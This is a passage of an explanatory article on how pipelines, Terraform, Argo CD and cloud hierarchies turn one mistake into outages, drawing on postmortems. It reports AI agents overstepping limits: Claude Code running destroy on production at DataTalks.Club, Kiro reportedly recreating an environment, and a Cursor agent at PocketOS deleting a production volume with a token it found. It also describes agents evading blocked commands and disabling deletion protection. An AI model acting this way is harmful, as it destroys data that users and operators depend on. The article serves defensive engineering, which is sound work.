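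1. The agent saves the script as a *commit*, a recorded set of changes to the code, and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the commit into the main version.
2. The pipeline creates a test database, runs the migration on it and runs the automated tests.
3. A reviewer approves the request, or a rule accepts anything that passes the tests.
4. The pipeline installs the new version in *staging*, a rehearsal copy of the whole system, and runs the migration there.
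5. It does the same in production, logging in to each regional database with a stored password.
6. The ten primaries delete their orders, and replication repeats the deletion on the twenty replicas.

The agent never connected to a production database, yet all thirty copies are empty. The tests in step 2 may well have passed, because a test database usually contains only test orders, and an empty table is the correct result there.

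The damage spreads so widely because the pipeline's stored password has to let it alter every database it maintains. This puts all ten regions in one failure domain. An agent that can get a change merged can in effect use that password, whatever its own account allows. If the approval in step 3 is automatic, only the tests can stop a bad change.

Some faulty database migrations get past tests. GitLab, which makes a development platform with built-in pipelines, found that some migrations worked on a developer's machine but failed in staging and production. Others worked in staging but still caused production incidents, according to its *Database Testing* (2021).

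In January 2024, a database migration deleted production data at Linear, a company that makes project-management software. The migration ran `TRUNCATE new_table CASCADE`. `CASCADE` extended the command to every table whose rows referred to the named one, which emptied related production tables. Automated checks had missed the command, according to dbaplus Community's *How Linear's Biggest Outage Happened*.

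### When the tests fail and the release goes ahead

Tests also give no protection if the pipeline ignores their results. Tuist, which sells tools to app developers, describes such a case in its *Postmortem* (2026), an account of an outage and its causes. On 19 August 2026, every read and write of one of the company's database tables failed for about 21 minutes.

Two developers gave different migrations the same hand-written version number. Each database keeps a list of the migrations it has run, and that number was already on every list, so the pipeline skipped the second migration in every environment. The new code then looked for two columns that didn't exist.

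The automated tests had reported the duplicate number two hours and fifteen minutes before the release, but nobody read the message, and a failed test on the main version of the code did not block a release. Twelve of the last twenty test runs there had failed, so one more failure looked normal. The pull request had merged based on a test run 26 hours earlier, before the conflicting migration was added.

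Tuist lost no data and doesn't attribute the error to an AI agent. Its main remedy is a merge queue, which tests each change together with everything merged ahead of it. The queue should matter more as agents submit more changes at the same time, because changes that pass tests separately can still fail when combined.

### Tests that ran against the live database

Postmortems from Travis CI, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare show how a pipeline or the systems around it can spread a mistake. None of the companies attributes its outage to an AI agent. Travis CI and Microsoft lost databases, while Google and Cloudflare sent out bad configuration.

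Travis CI ran tests for other companies' code. At 12:04 UTC on 13 March 2018, somebody accidentally ran a query that truncated all the tables in its production database, according to its postmortem, as quoted in the reliability engineering newsletter SRE Weekly. The query came from a test suite. Test suites often empty their database before they start so that data left over from the last run can't affect the results. An environment variable, a setting that programs read from the session they run in, pointed these tests at production.

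GitHub, the code-hosting service, had made nearly the same mistake in November 2010. An engineer was upgrading its continuous integration system when a configuration error made the system run in production. The system destroyed and re-created the database before every test run, so it did this to the live database. GitHub began restoring the latest backup at once, but a very large table of site events slowed the restore so much that the engineers eventually decided to skip that table, according to GitHub's *Today’s Outage*.

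In both cases, the test code worked as intended and only the database address was wrong. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* describes a similar mistake. During work on a disaster recovery process, a programming error changed the default target of a restore from "test" to "production". The university's engineers blamed the first warning signs on an unrelated surge in load.

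An agent that runs tests in a developer's terminal usually inherits its environment variables, so it can repeat the Travis CI accident by running an ordinary test command. Checking that the database's name contains "test" would stop many of these accidents. Keeping the production password out of the test environment is safer, because the tests then can't log in to the production database even if they're pointed at it.

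### A cleanup job in Brazil

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and running pipelines. On 24 May 2023, it went down in the South Brazil region from 12:10 to 22:31 UTC after a cleanup job deleted 17 production databases, according to WinBuzzer (2023).

The job was meant to delete old database snapshots. Microsoft's developers were replacing an outdated set of code packages with a newer one, which meant mechanically rewriting many calls. Eric Mattingly, a Microsoft engineering manager quoted by Data Center Dynamics, said the large pull request hid a mistake that replaced a call to delete a database with a call to delete the server. A server in Azure's SQL service is a container for databases, so deleting it deleted all 17.

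Microsoft had first installed the new version on its internal Azure DevOps organization and left it there for several days. That organization had no snapshots, so the job had nothing to delete and the faulty line never ran. The next group included South Brazil, which had a snapshot old enough for the job to delete.

Customers can't restore a deleted Azure SQL server themselves, so the Azure DevOps team had to wait for Azure engineers. The databases were restored, but Techzine reports that reconciling their different backup configurations took more time.

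Companies now give agents work like mechanical rewriting across a large code base. A reviewer who has approved two hundred correct substitutions can easily miss that the next one has "server" where it should have "database", whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Configuration that skipped the stages

Companies often release new code region by region but send configuration (the settings and lists that the code reads while running) to every region at once. Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began this way. The failed program, Service Control, checks requests to Google's cloud services against customers' permissions and quotas.

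Google had added a new quota check and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody inserted such a policy with some fields unintentionally blank. The database replicated it worldwide within seconds, according to excerpts from Google's report in Willison (2025). In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

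The new code did not handle this error properly and had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a new function for a few projects or regions at a time. Google concluded that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, according to the copy of its report published by Ventrata, a company affected by the outage. The developers had included a "red button" to turn the new check off, but once an outage has reached every region, such a switch can only shorten it.

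Engineers bypassed the check, and most regions recovered within two hours. The us-central1 region took much longer because its policy database became overloaded, and several products had backlogs for up to another hour, according to Google's statement in Hollywood Life's *Google Cloud Outages* (2025). Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reports that Google's incident notice stayed open for 7 hours and 27 minutes. The outage caused failed requests and delays, but Google did not have to restore deleted data.

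Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. One of its products estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot, using a list of traits called features. A database query produces a new file of these features every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends the file to its entire network so it can respond quickly when bots change tactics.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions on that database, one part of the cluster at a time. On the updated parts, the query also covered a second set of tables and returned duplicate rows. The resulting file contained more than 200 features instead of the usual 60 or so. The software on Cloudflare's machines had reserved memory for only 200 features and crashed when it loaded the file, according to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025).

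Rolling out the database change gradually made bad files less frequent, but each one still went to the whole network. Suppose a tenth of the cluster has the new permissions and each query runs on a random part of it. Each file then has a one-in-ten chance of being bad. Twelve files are produced an hour, so the chance of at least one bad file in an hour is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent.

The outage was also harder to diagnose because the network failed when a bad file arrived and recovered when a good one replaced it. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, and their status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and sent out an older, good file. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after customers saw the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

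The same channel spread both the bad file and the good one in minutes, so slowing it down would also delay fixes. But the bad file crashed the software as soon as it loaded, so a trial of a minute or two on a few machines would probably have exposed it. Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and to add more switches for turning features off worldwide.

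### Amazon's disputed outages

The best-known reports of AI-assisted changes causing outages concern Amazon, and the company disputes them. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. AWS published an unusually pointed rebuttal, according to GeekWire.

In March the newspaper reported that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon reviewed them at a regular weekly meeting. Roytburg adds that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. Amazon had at first blamed "a software code deployment" for one outage, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*.

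Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies that AWS was involved in the March incidents and denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, an article in the newsletter Last Week in AWS, mocked the company for publishing two such corrections in three weeks.

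Both sides accept that bad advice from an AI tool contributed to one outage. They disagree about how many other outages AI contributed to and whether it is fair to call AI the cause. Amazon knows its own systems best, but it sells AI coding tools and has reason to play down their part. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims, which is a reason to treat the press account with caution too. Neither account establishes that a pipeline spread a faulty change written by an AI model.

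Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation is the most useful part of its statement for containment, and it would be just as true if the engineer had read the outdated wiki directly.

### Releasing a change in stages

A *staged rollout* installs a change on part of the system, waits, and continues only if that part is still healthy. Engineers often call the parts rings. The first ring may be the company's own staff, the next a small region, and the last the largest customers. Many pipelines halt automatically if errors or response times rise above a limit during the wait, and some also reinstall the previous version.

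The damage then depends on how far the change gets before somebody or something detects it. Exposure equals the share of copies reached before detection. For equal stages, this works out as:

stages reached = 1 + (time to detection ÷ waiting time, rounded down), up to the total number of stages

The shop could treat its ten regions as ten equal stages. With an hour between stages, a mistake that shows up after 20 minutes has reached one region, or 10 percent of the databases. A mistake that takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to show up has reached four regions.

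| Wait between stages | Found after 20 minutes | Found after 3 h 20 min | Found after 10 hours | Start of the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | Immediately |
| 1 hour | 10% | 40% | 100% | After 9 hours |
| 6 hours | 10% | 10% | 20% | After 54 hours |
| 24 hours | 10% | 10% | 10% | After 9 days |

The drawback is the delay shown in the last column. Nine days is a long time to wait for a security fix, so companies usually keep a faster route for emergencies. An agent that can label its own change urgent can use that route too. Making the first stage much smaller than the rest also helps limit the damage. If it contains 1 percent of customers, a mistake that appears quickly affects only that 1 percent.

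In the beta-factor model, waiting lowers β, because a change that stops after one region is no longer a common cause of failure for all ten. This assumes that the mistake takes effect as soon as the change arrives, but at Google the faulty code passed through every region without running, and the policy that triggered it was not rolled out in stages. Microsoft's internal ring had no snapshots, so days of waiting there revealed nothing, although the rings did keep the cleanup job from deleting servers in regions it had not yet reached. A first stage is only useful if it contains the kinds of data and activity that later stages do.

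The stages also need separate databases. Companies often roll out a new version to 1 percent of their web servers first, while all the servers share one database. If the migration runs before the rollout starts, it deletes everyone's orders, and updating the servers gradually doesn't limit the damage.

Automatic halts often miss deletions because they mostly check for errors, crashes and slow responses, as failover programs do. An empty orders table causes few of these, and pages may even load faster. A halt that compares the number of orders before and after the migration would catch the missing WHERE clause within seconds, but someone has to add that check beforehand.

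### Why reverting the code leaves the table empty

When a release goes wrong, engineers usually revert it. In Git, this creates a new commit that undoes the text changes made by the bad one, and the pipeline then installs the earlier version of the program. Reverting works well for faults in code and configuration because the company still has the complete old version. Cloudflare's main repair, for example, was to restore an old file.

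Git stores the migration script but not the rows that the script deleted. Reverting `DELETE FROM orders` removes that line from the code, but the orders table stays empty in all ten regions because the migration has already run on every database. The orders have to be restored from a backup. Microsoft needed ten hours because it had to restore data this way, while Cloudflare could replace its file in minutes.

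Many migration tools let developers write a reverse script alongside each migration, but these scripts restore a database's structure better than its contents. If a migration removes a column of customers' phone numbers, the reverse script can recreate the column, but it will be empty.

Removing a database column can prevent the old code from running. *Downtime Post Mortem* (dwbutler, 2018) describes a small outage in which developers released code that had passed all its tests but stopped the server from starting. The same release had removed a column that the previous version needed, so that version was no longer compatible with the database. The service was down for 14 minutes.

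Developers can avoid this by splitting the release. They first publish code that no longer uses the column, then remove the column in a migration some weeks later. Until then, they can go back to the old code with the data intact. The same approach works for rows. One migration can mark the test orders as hidden, a form of soft delete, and a later one can delete them if nobody has noticed real orders missing.

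A pipeline can also require a person to approve any migration that contains DROP, TRUNCATE or a DELETE without a WHERE clause before it runs. This check would have flagged Linear's command and the agent's script, but not Microsoft's cleanup job, which was ordinary program code that deleted the server through the control plane after the release.

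## How can infrastructure-as-code delete a whole production system?

Microsoft's cleanup job deleted one server and its databases, but *infrastructure-as-code* tools can delete a company's servers, networks and databases at once. Engineers describe a system in text files, and a program builds it through the control plane. The team can use the same files to rebuild the system in another region, and can check in Git who changed which setting. But the program's credentials usually allow it to delete whatever it can create, and engineers increasingly let AI agents run it.

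Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one of the best-known of these programs. It works with a desired state, the configuration engineers write, and a real state, whatever exists at the cloud provider. A *state file* links the two. It records, for instance, that the "orders database" in the configuration is the real database with the identifier db-1. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and relied on tags on cloud resources, but not all resources support tags.

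Engineers mostly use three commands, which HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* describes:

- `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to make the real system match the configuration, without making them.
- `terraform apply` draws up the same list, asks for confirmation and makes the changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file, also after asking. It has the same effect as removing every resource from the configuration and running `apply`.

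An option called `-auto-approve` skips the confirmation.

According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates any resource that is in the configuration but isn't linked to a real object in the state file. It destroys any resource that is in the state file but no longer in the configuration. If a setting has changed, Terraform updates the resource, or destroys and re-creates it if the provider doesn't allow an update. Re-creating a web server is usually harmless, but re-creating a database leaves it empty.

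Before planning, Terraform queries the provider about the resources in the state file. It doesn't search the account for others, so the plan doesn't reflect a production system that is missing from the file.

### The same command with two state files

Suppose the shop's configuration describes a network, a server and a database, which exist as net-1, server-1 and db-1. An engineer then runs Terraform from a new laptop that has the configuration but not the state file.

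| State file lists | What exists | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| net-1, server-1, db-1 | The same three | `apply` | No changes |
| Nothing | The same three | `apply` | Creates net-2, server-2 and an empty db-2 |
| net-2, server-2, db-2 | All six | `destroy` | Deletes the three duplicates |
| net-1, server-1, db-1 | All six | `destroy` | Deletes production and leaves the duplicates |

If the state file is missing, `apply` creates duplicate resources, which wastes money and causes confusion, but it deletes nothing. (Some duplicates may not be created, because providers require certain names to be unique.) `terraform destroy` is the right command for cleaning up the duplicates as long as the state file lists only them. If someone copies the old state file into the folder first, the same command deletes the shop. Plain `apply` could also delete the shop if the folder held the old state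 file and a different project's configuration.

An infrastructure-as-code tool uses its state file much as a sync client uses its record of a folder. But a sync service normally keeps deleted files for a few weeks, while a cloud provider may delete a database permanently as soon as it receives the request. A single mistake involving a state file can also affect every resource listed in it.

### DataTalks.Club

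Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second project's website to AWS. Terraform already managed the platform that stored the students' coursework, and Grigorev decided to add the new site to the same Terraform setup. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, according to his *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

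That post and an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, give this sequence:

1. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `plan` and `apply` on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, though he thought it was in S3, Amazon's file storage. Terraform planned about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had started creating them before he could react.
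2. Grigorev stopped it, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, state file included, and copied it over. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice.
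4. The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one at a time. It proposed `terraform destroy` instead, calling this "cleaner and simpler". Terraform had created the duplicates, so the proposal seemed sensible to Grigorev and he let it run.
5. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the platform's database, private network, application cluster and load balancers.

Grigorev wasn't alarmed at first because AWS backed up the database every night, but the backups had been deleted too. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10 percent to his AWS bill, and AWS then found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. The database was restored about 24 hours after the deletion. It held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, including a table of coursework answers with 1,943,200 rows. Without the snapshot, the older courses' records would have been permanently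 lost.

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He had delegated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to the agent and had never fully tested restoring from a backup. In the interview he didn't blame Claude, but said that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked a production state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`. That seems a fair division of responsibility, since the agent gave good advice about the setup but later replaced the state file and proposed a `destroy` without checking what the new file listed. Both accounts come from Grigorev, though he had little to gain from making himself look careless.

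A preview would probably have exposed the mistake. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, `terraform plan -destroy` shows what a `destroy` would delete without deleting anything. Here the list would have included the course database. The confirmation prompt displays much the same list, but the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the prompt.

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he waited for AWS:

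- He set up backups in S3 that Terraform doesn't manage, and turned on versioning, so that S3 keeps earlier versions of a deleted file.
- At about 3 a.m. each night, a program creates a new database from the 2 a.m. backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. It then stops the database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy.
- He turned on protection against deletion in both Terraform and AWS.
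- He moved the state file to S3, where every computer uses the same one.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands or write files there. The agent can help prepare a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself.

He later gave the new site its own Terraform project as well. He kept everything in one AWS account because he thought a second would be too much work for one person.

### Spotify's deleted clusters

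The music streaming company Spotify lost much more equipment with far less effect on its users. It was moving its services to Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster, and had three production clusters, in Europe, the United States and Asia. Xia (2019) described how his team deleted them, with no AI agent involved, in the conference talk *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*.

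Xia, an infrastructure engineer, meant to delete a test cluster but instead deleted a production cluster of 50 machines running dozens of workloads. Rebuilding it took three and a quarter hours because the creation scripts had bugs, the documentation was incomplete, and a failed attempt meant starting over. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes a similar accident, in which a script for deleting test clusters ran against a production cluster and removed some of its components. Engineers repaired it in 38 minutes.

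Spotify's team then started describing its clusters in Terraform to prevent accidental deletions. This work caused a second accident a month after the first. Nobody had realised that test builds of proposed changes were altering the shared state file, and two pull requests merged in the wrong order. When the team tried to re-create the lost cluster, Terraform lacked the permissions to do it. The engineers granted a slightly different set, which changed the cluster information available to Terraform and made matters worse. The incident lasted from 8 p.m. to 5 a.m.

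Users hardly noticed because Spotify had advised its teams to move only some of each service's instances to Kubernetes and keep the rest on ordinary virtual machines. By late 2018, 50 teams were using the clusters, according to iximiuz Labs' *Incident file*. After the deletion, engineers stopped listing the lost cluster in the company's internal service directory, and programs that used the directory connected to the virtual machines instead. One team had to create extra machines to handle the load.

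The command that deleted Spotify's clusters could not affect its virtual machines, whereas Grigorev's whole platform was recorded in one state file. Spotify's surviving instances could also replace the lost ones directly, since any copy of a web service can answer a request. If the clusters had held the only copy of users' playlists, the virtual machines could not have supplied it. Xia called the team's backups of the clusters essential, and the team had already tested restoring from them. With practice, it cut the time to restore even a larger cluster to an hour.

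### "Delete and recreate the environment"

The December 2025 AWS outage, one of those that Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about, also reportedly involved a deletion. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that such outages were small but foreseeable, because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

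Amazon blames user error, saying someone had set up a role with the wrong access permissions. It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. That region was one of two in mainland China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the outage and has since required peer review for production access.

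The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't discuss whether Kiro deleted anything. An agent may well have chosen a drastic repair, and overly broad permissions may have allowed it. Amazon hasn't published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't check what was deleted or why the recovery took 13 hours.

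Deleting and re-creating an environment is normal in infrastructure-as-code, and it is often the quickest way to repair a system that stores no data. An agent that has learned this habit on web servers could do great damage by applying it to a database.

### Programs that keep correcting

Terraform changes infrastructure only when somebody runs it, whereas a *reconciler* continuously compares the desired state with the real one and corrects any difference. Argo CD, a widely used reconciler for Kubernetes, reads the desired state from Git and by default checks for changes every two to three minutes. Once an agent's change is merged, it can take effect without anyone running a command.

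Deleting resources that are no longer in Git is called *pruning*, and it follows a simple rule:

resources to delete = resources that exist − resources that should exist

If a cluster runs 200 services and Git lists 199 of them, the reconciler deletes the unlisted one. If the list comes back empty, it deletes all 200. An empty list is more often an accident than a request to shut everything down. Someone may have moved a folder, a template may have produced no output, or a program may have treated a server's failure to answer as an empty reply.

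Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes two defaults that guard against this. Automated sync doesn't prune unless an administrator turns pruning on. Even then, it won't reduce an application to zero resources unless the administrator has set `allowEmpty`. The second guard applies only at exactly zero, so it wouldn't stop a sync that cuts a list of 200 services to one.

At Adevinta, an online classifieds company, maintenance on a Git server made it return errors to the controller that generates Argo CD's applications, and the applications disappeared the same day. Some of the objects they managed kept running because nobody had set the markers that extend a deletion to everything an application manages. Administrators can prevent this controller from deleting applications, but according to the Argo CD Operator documentation, deleting the object the controller generates them from may still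 remove them.

A wrong name can do as much damage as an empty list. On 17 September 2021, developers at InfluxData, which runs a cloud database service, added a small application to a production cluster in Europe. They mistakenly gave it the same name as the service's main application. Argo CD treated the new application as a replacement for the main one, which it deleted, according to InfluxData's *EU-Central-1 is down*. Reviewers had seen the change beforehand, but it looked like an addition.

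The developers merged the change at 10:22 UTC, and the first failures appeared three minutes later. InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* explains that they started to revert it but soon stopped, because Argo CD would have created a new installation without the customers' data. Most of the data was still on its disks, because the company had set them to outlive the Kubernetes objects that used them. The engineers reconnected these disks by hand, restored the rest of the data from backups, and turned Argo CD back on only towards the end. Full service returned at 16:04, with no stored data lost. InfluxData has since marked everything that stores data with `Prune=false`, so that Argo CD leaves it in place.

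### An empty value at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 involved the opposite mistake, in which an empty value selected everything for deletion. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Cloudflare's staff removed departing customers' address blocks by hand, and engineers wrote a regular cleanup task to automate this.

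In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) report that the task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter `pending_delete` without a value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every customer's block, and the task began deleting them.

The deletions ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC, when an engineer stopped the task. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its customers' 4,306 blocks. The rest would have taken another two hours and 25 minutes at the same rate, so the task was slow enough for the engineer to stop it before it reached about three quarters of the blocks. Most of the affected customers could restore their own addresses from Cloudflare's dashboard, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers restored the last of these at 23:03. Laravel Cloud, a hosting service, tried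 to use the dashboard, but the restore option was unavailable. Its outage lasted about three and a quarter hours, according to Laravel (2026).

Cloudflare doesn't attribute the mistake to an AI agent. Its tests had covered a customer removing addresses, but not the task acting on its own. The task was part of a programme to replace risky manual changes with safer automated ones. Similarly, Spotify's second accident resulted from work to prevent a repeat of the first.

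Cloudflare now plans a *circuit breaker*, which stops changes that are too fast or too broad. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have halted this task within a minute. Such a limit also catches a list that is much too short, whereas Argo CD's guard catches only an empty one.

### What an agent can switch off

Terraform users can choose from several protections, but an agent working with an engineer's full credentials can remove most of them.

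| Protection | What it prevents | What an agent with the same credentials can do |
|---|---|---|
| `prevent_destroy` | Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the resource | Edit the setting out of the configuration |
| Deletion protection | The cloud provider refuses to delete the database | Turn it off, then delete |
| Remote state | Work with a missing or outdated state file | Overwrite the file, or run `destroy` with the correct one |
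| Reviewed plans | Changes that a person would recognise as wrong | Run `apply` directly, unless only the pipeline can |
| Separate accounts | Any access to production from a development login | Nothing, unless it finds a production login |

Terraform reads `prevent_destroy` from the configuration and doesn't record it in the state file. If an agent removes the database's whole entry while tidying the configuration, the protection disappears too, and the next `apply` deletes the database. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, nurhun asked how to rule out deletion by any means. The reply was that only a policy outside Terraform can do this, since the configuration must always allow changes to the setting.

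*Deletion protection* is such an outside policy. The provider enforces it whether the request comes from Terraform, a script or the website. It would have saved Grigorev's database, though perhaps not the servers around it. It doesn't stop anyone from dropping tables inside the database, and, as Grigorev acknowledges, anyone with permission to change the database's settings can switch it off. An agent trying to finish a cleanup could easily do so when the provider refuses the deletion, especially if the error message names the setting. Some providers let a company's administrators forbid deletions for a whole account, and an ordinary login can't lift that ban.

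Storing the state file remotely would have prevented the duplicates at DataTalks.Club. HashiCorp's *State* recommends remote storage because a local file is easy to lose. Remote storage does not protect against `destroy`, which deletes production more reliably when the state file is correct.

Reviewing a dry run of a change is more useful than reviewing its text. InfluxData's reviewers approved a change that looked like an addition, but a dry run would have listed a deletion. After its accidents, Spotify attached the dry run to each pull request and rejected builds whose output contained words such as "destroy". But a review can only stop an agent that has no other way to make the change. Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, recommends read-only credentials for dry runs and write access only for the pipeline that applies approved changes. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork,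 which sells such a pipeline, but the advice doesn't depend on the product. State files can contain passwords, though, so an agent with read-only access might still find one that lets it log in to the database.

Blocking particular commands is weaker still. In the interview with Rootly, Grigorev recalls a social media post about an agent whose owner had blocked `rm -rf`, so the agent wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. He concluded that an agent shouldn't have access to production, and that anything serious needs a separate account to ensure this. His own setup uses a single account, which leaves the exported backups exposed. A login with full rights there could turn off deletion protection, delete the database, and then delete the copies in S3 along with their earlier versions.

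## Why do backups disappear with the data they protect?

Grigorev lost his nightly backups along with his database because AWS kept them only as long as the database existed. A backup protects against a mistake only if the same mistake can't also destroy the backup.

Suppose the shop backs up its orders database every night. The backup could share any of several things with the original:

| What the backup shares | What can destroy both |
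|---|---|
| The volume (a virtual disk) | Someone deletes or wipes the volume |
| A parent object in the control plane | Someone deletes the parent, and its backups go with it |
| A credential | One login sends two deletions, one after the other |
| An account | The provider closes or blocks the account |
| The backup software | The program that makes the copies has a fault |
| An encryption key | Someone deletes the key, and nobody can read either copy |

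A backup can be safe from one of these dangers and exposed to another. If the shop keeps its backup on a second volume in the same account, the backup survives if the first volume is deleted, but an agent with a full-access login can delete both. The weakest backup is a copy inside the database itself, such as a table called `orders_backup`. You can restore from it if somebody garbles the orders table, but dropping the database removes both tables. Agents have also deleted backup tables directly in tests.

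### Cascading deletion

Cloud providers arrange what they host in a hierarchy. An account contains projects, a project contains databases, and a database has backups. In a *cascading deletion*, a request to delete one object also deletes everything below it. The `CASCADE` keyword in Linear's migration had this effect on tables, and control planes do the same to disks and backups.

Providers have sensible reasons to delete a project's disks and backups along with it. Otherwise, customers would keep paying for storage nobody used. Customers who delete personal data may also have a legal duty to erase every copy. But the provider receives the same request whether a customer wants the data permanently deleted or has made a mistake.

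Amazon's managed database service, RDS, treats different copies differently when somebody deletes a database instance (a database server that Amazon runs for the customer):

| Copy | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Automated backups (daily snapshots plus the change log) | RDS deletes them at once by default. If the request asks to retain them, they expire at the end of their normal retention period, which is 35 days at most |
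| Final snapshot | The request must either name one, which RDS then takes before deleting the instance, or explicitly decline it. It stays until someone deletes it |
| Manual snapshots taken earlier | They stay until someone deletes them |

Many Terraform tutorials turn off the final snapshot because `terraform destroy` stops with an error if the snapshot is on but the configuration doesn't name it. Engineers who copy those lines into a production configuration turn off the final snapshot there too.

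A final snapshot records the database only as it stood at the moment of deletion. If an agent empties the orders table at noon and deletes the instance at one o'clock, the final snapshot contains an empty table. The orders would survive only in retained automated backups or an older manual snapshot.

A login that can delete an instance can often delete its snapshots too. But deleting each snapshot takes a separate request, so a single mistaken command won't delete both the instance and its snapshots.

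### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, which was on the cloud hosting service Railway. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave this account before anyone had recovered the data:

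1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's interface carried it out without asking for confirmation.
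5. The production volume disappeared along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, who quotes this line from its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

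When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behavior, but this one is consistent with the request, which identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not mention an environment.

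Railway agrees about the token and the request, but in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full powers. Railway also had tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

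A token limited to staging should have failed against a production volume. But Crane also wanted tokens limited to specific operations, and the workspace and project tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited only by where they can act. A production token created for managing web addresses could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

The two accounts differ most on the backups. Crane believed they were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to them and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, Railway's website for customers. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups.

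On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The engineers probably used the offsite copies, although Abdelwahab doesn't say so outright. Alternatively, the cascade may have removed only the control plane's list of backups and left their contents on disk. Something similar may have happened at AWS, where support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see.

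Hidden copies like these saved both companies, but neither could have planned on them, because a customer can't list, test or restore such a copy without help. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

### Two ways to delete the same volume

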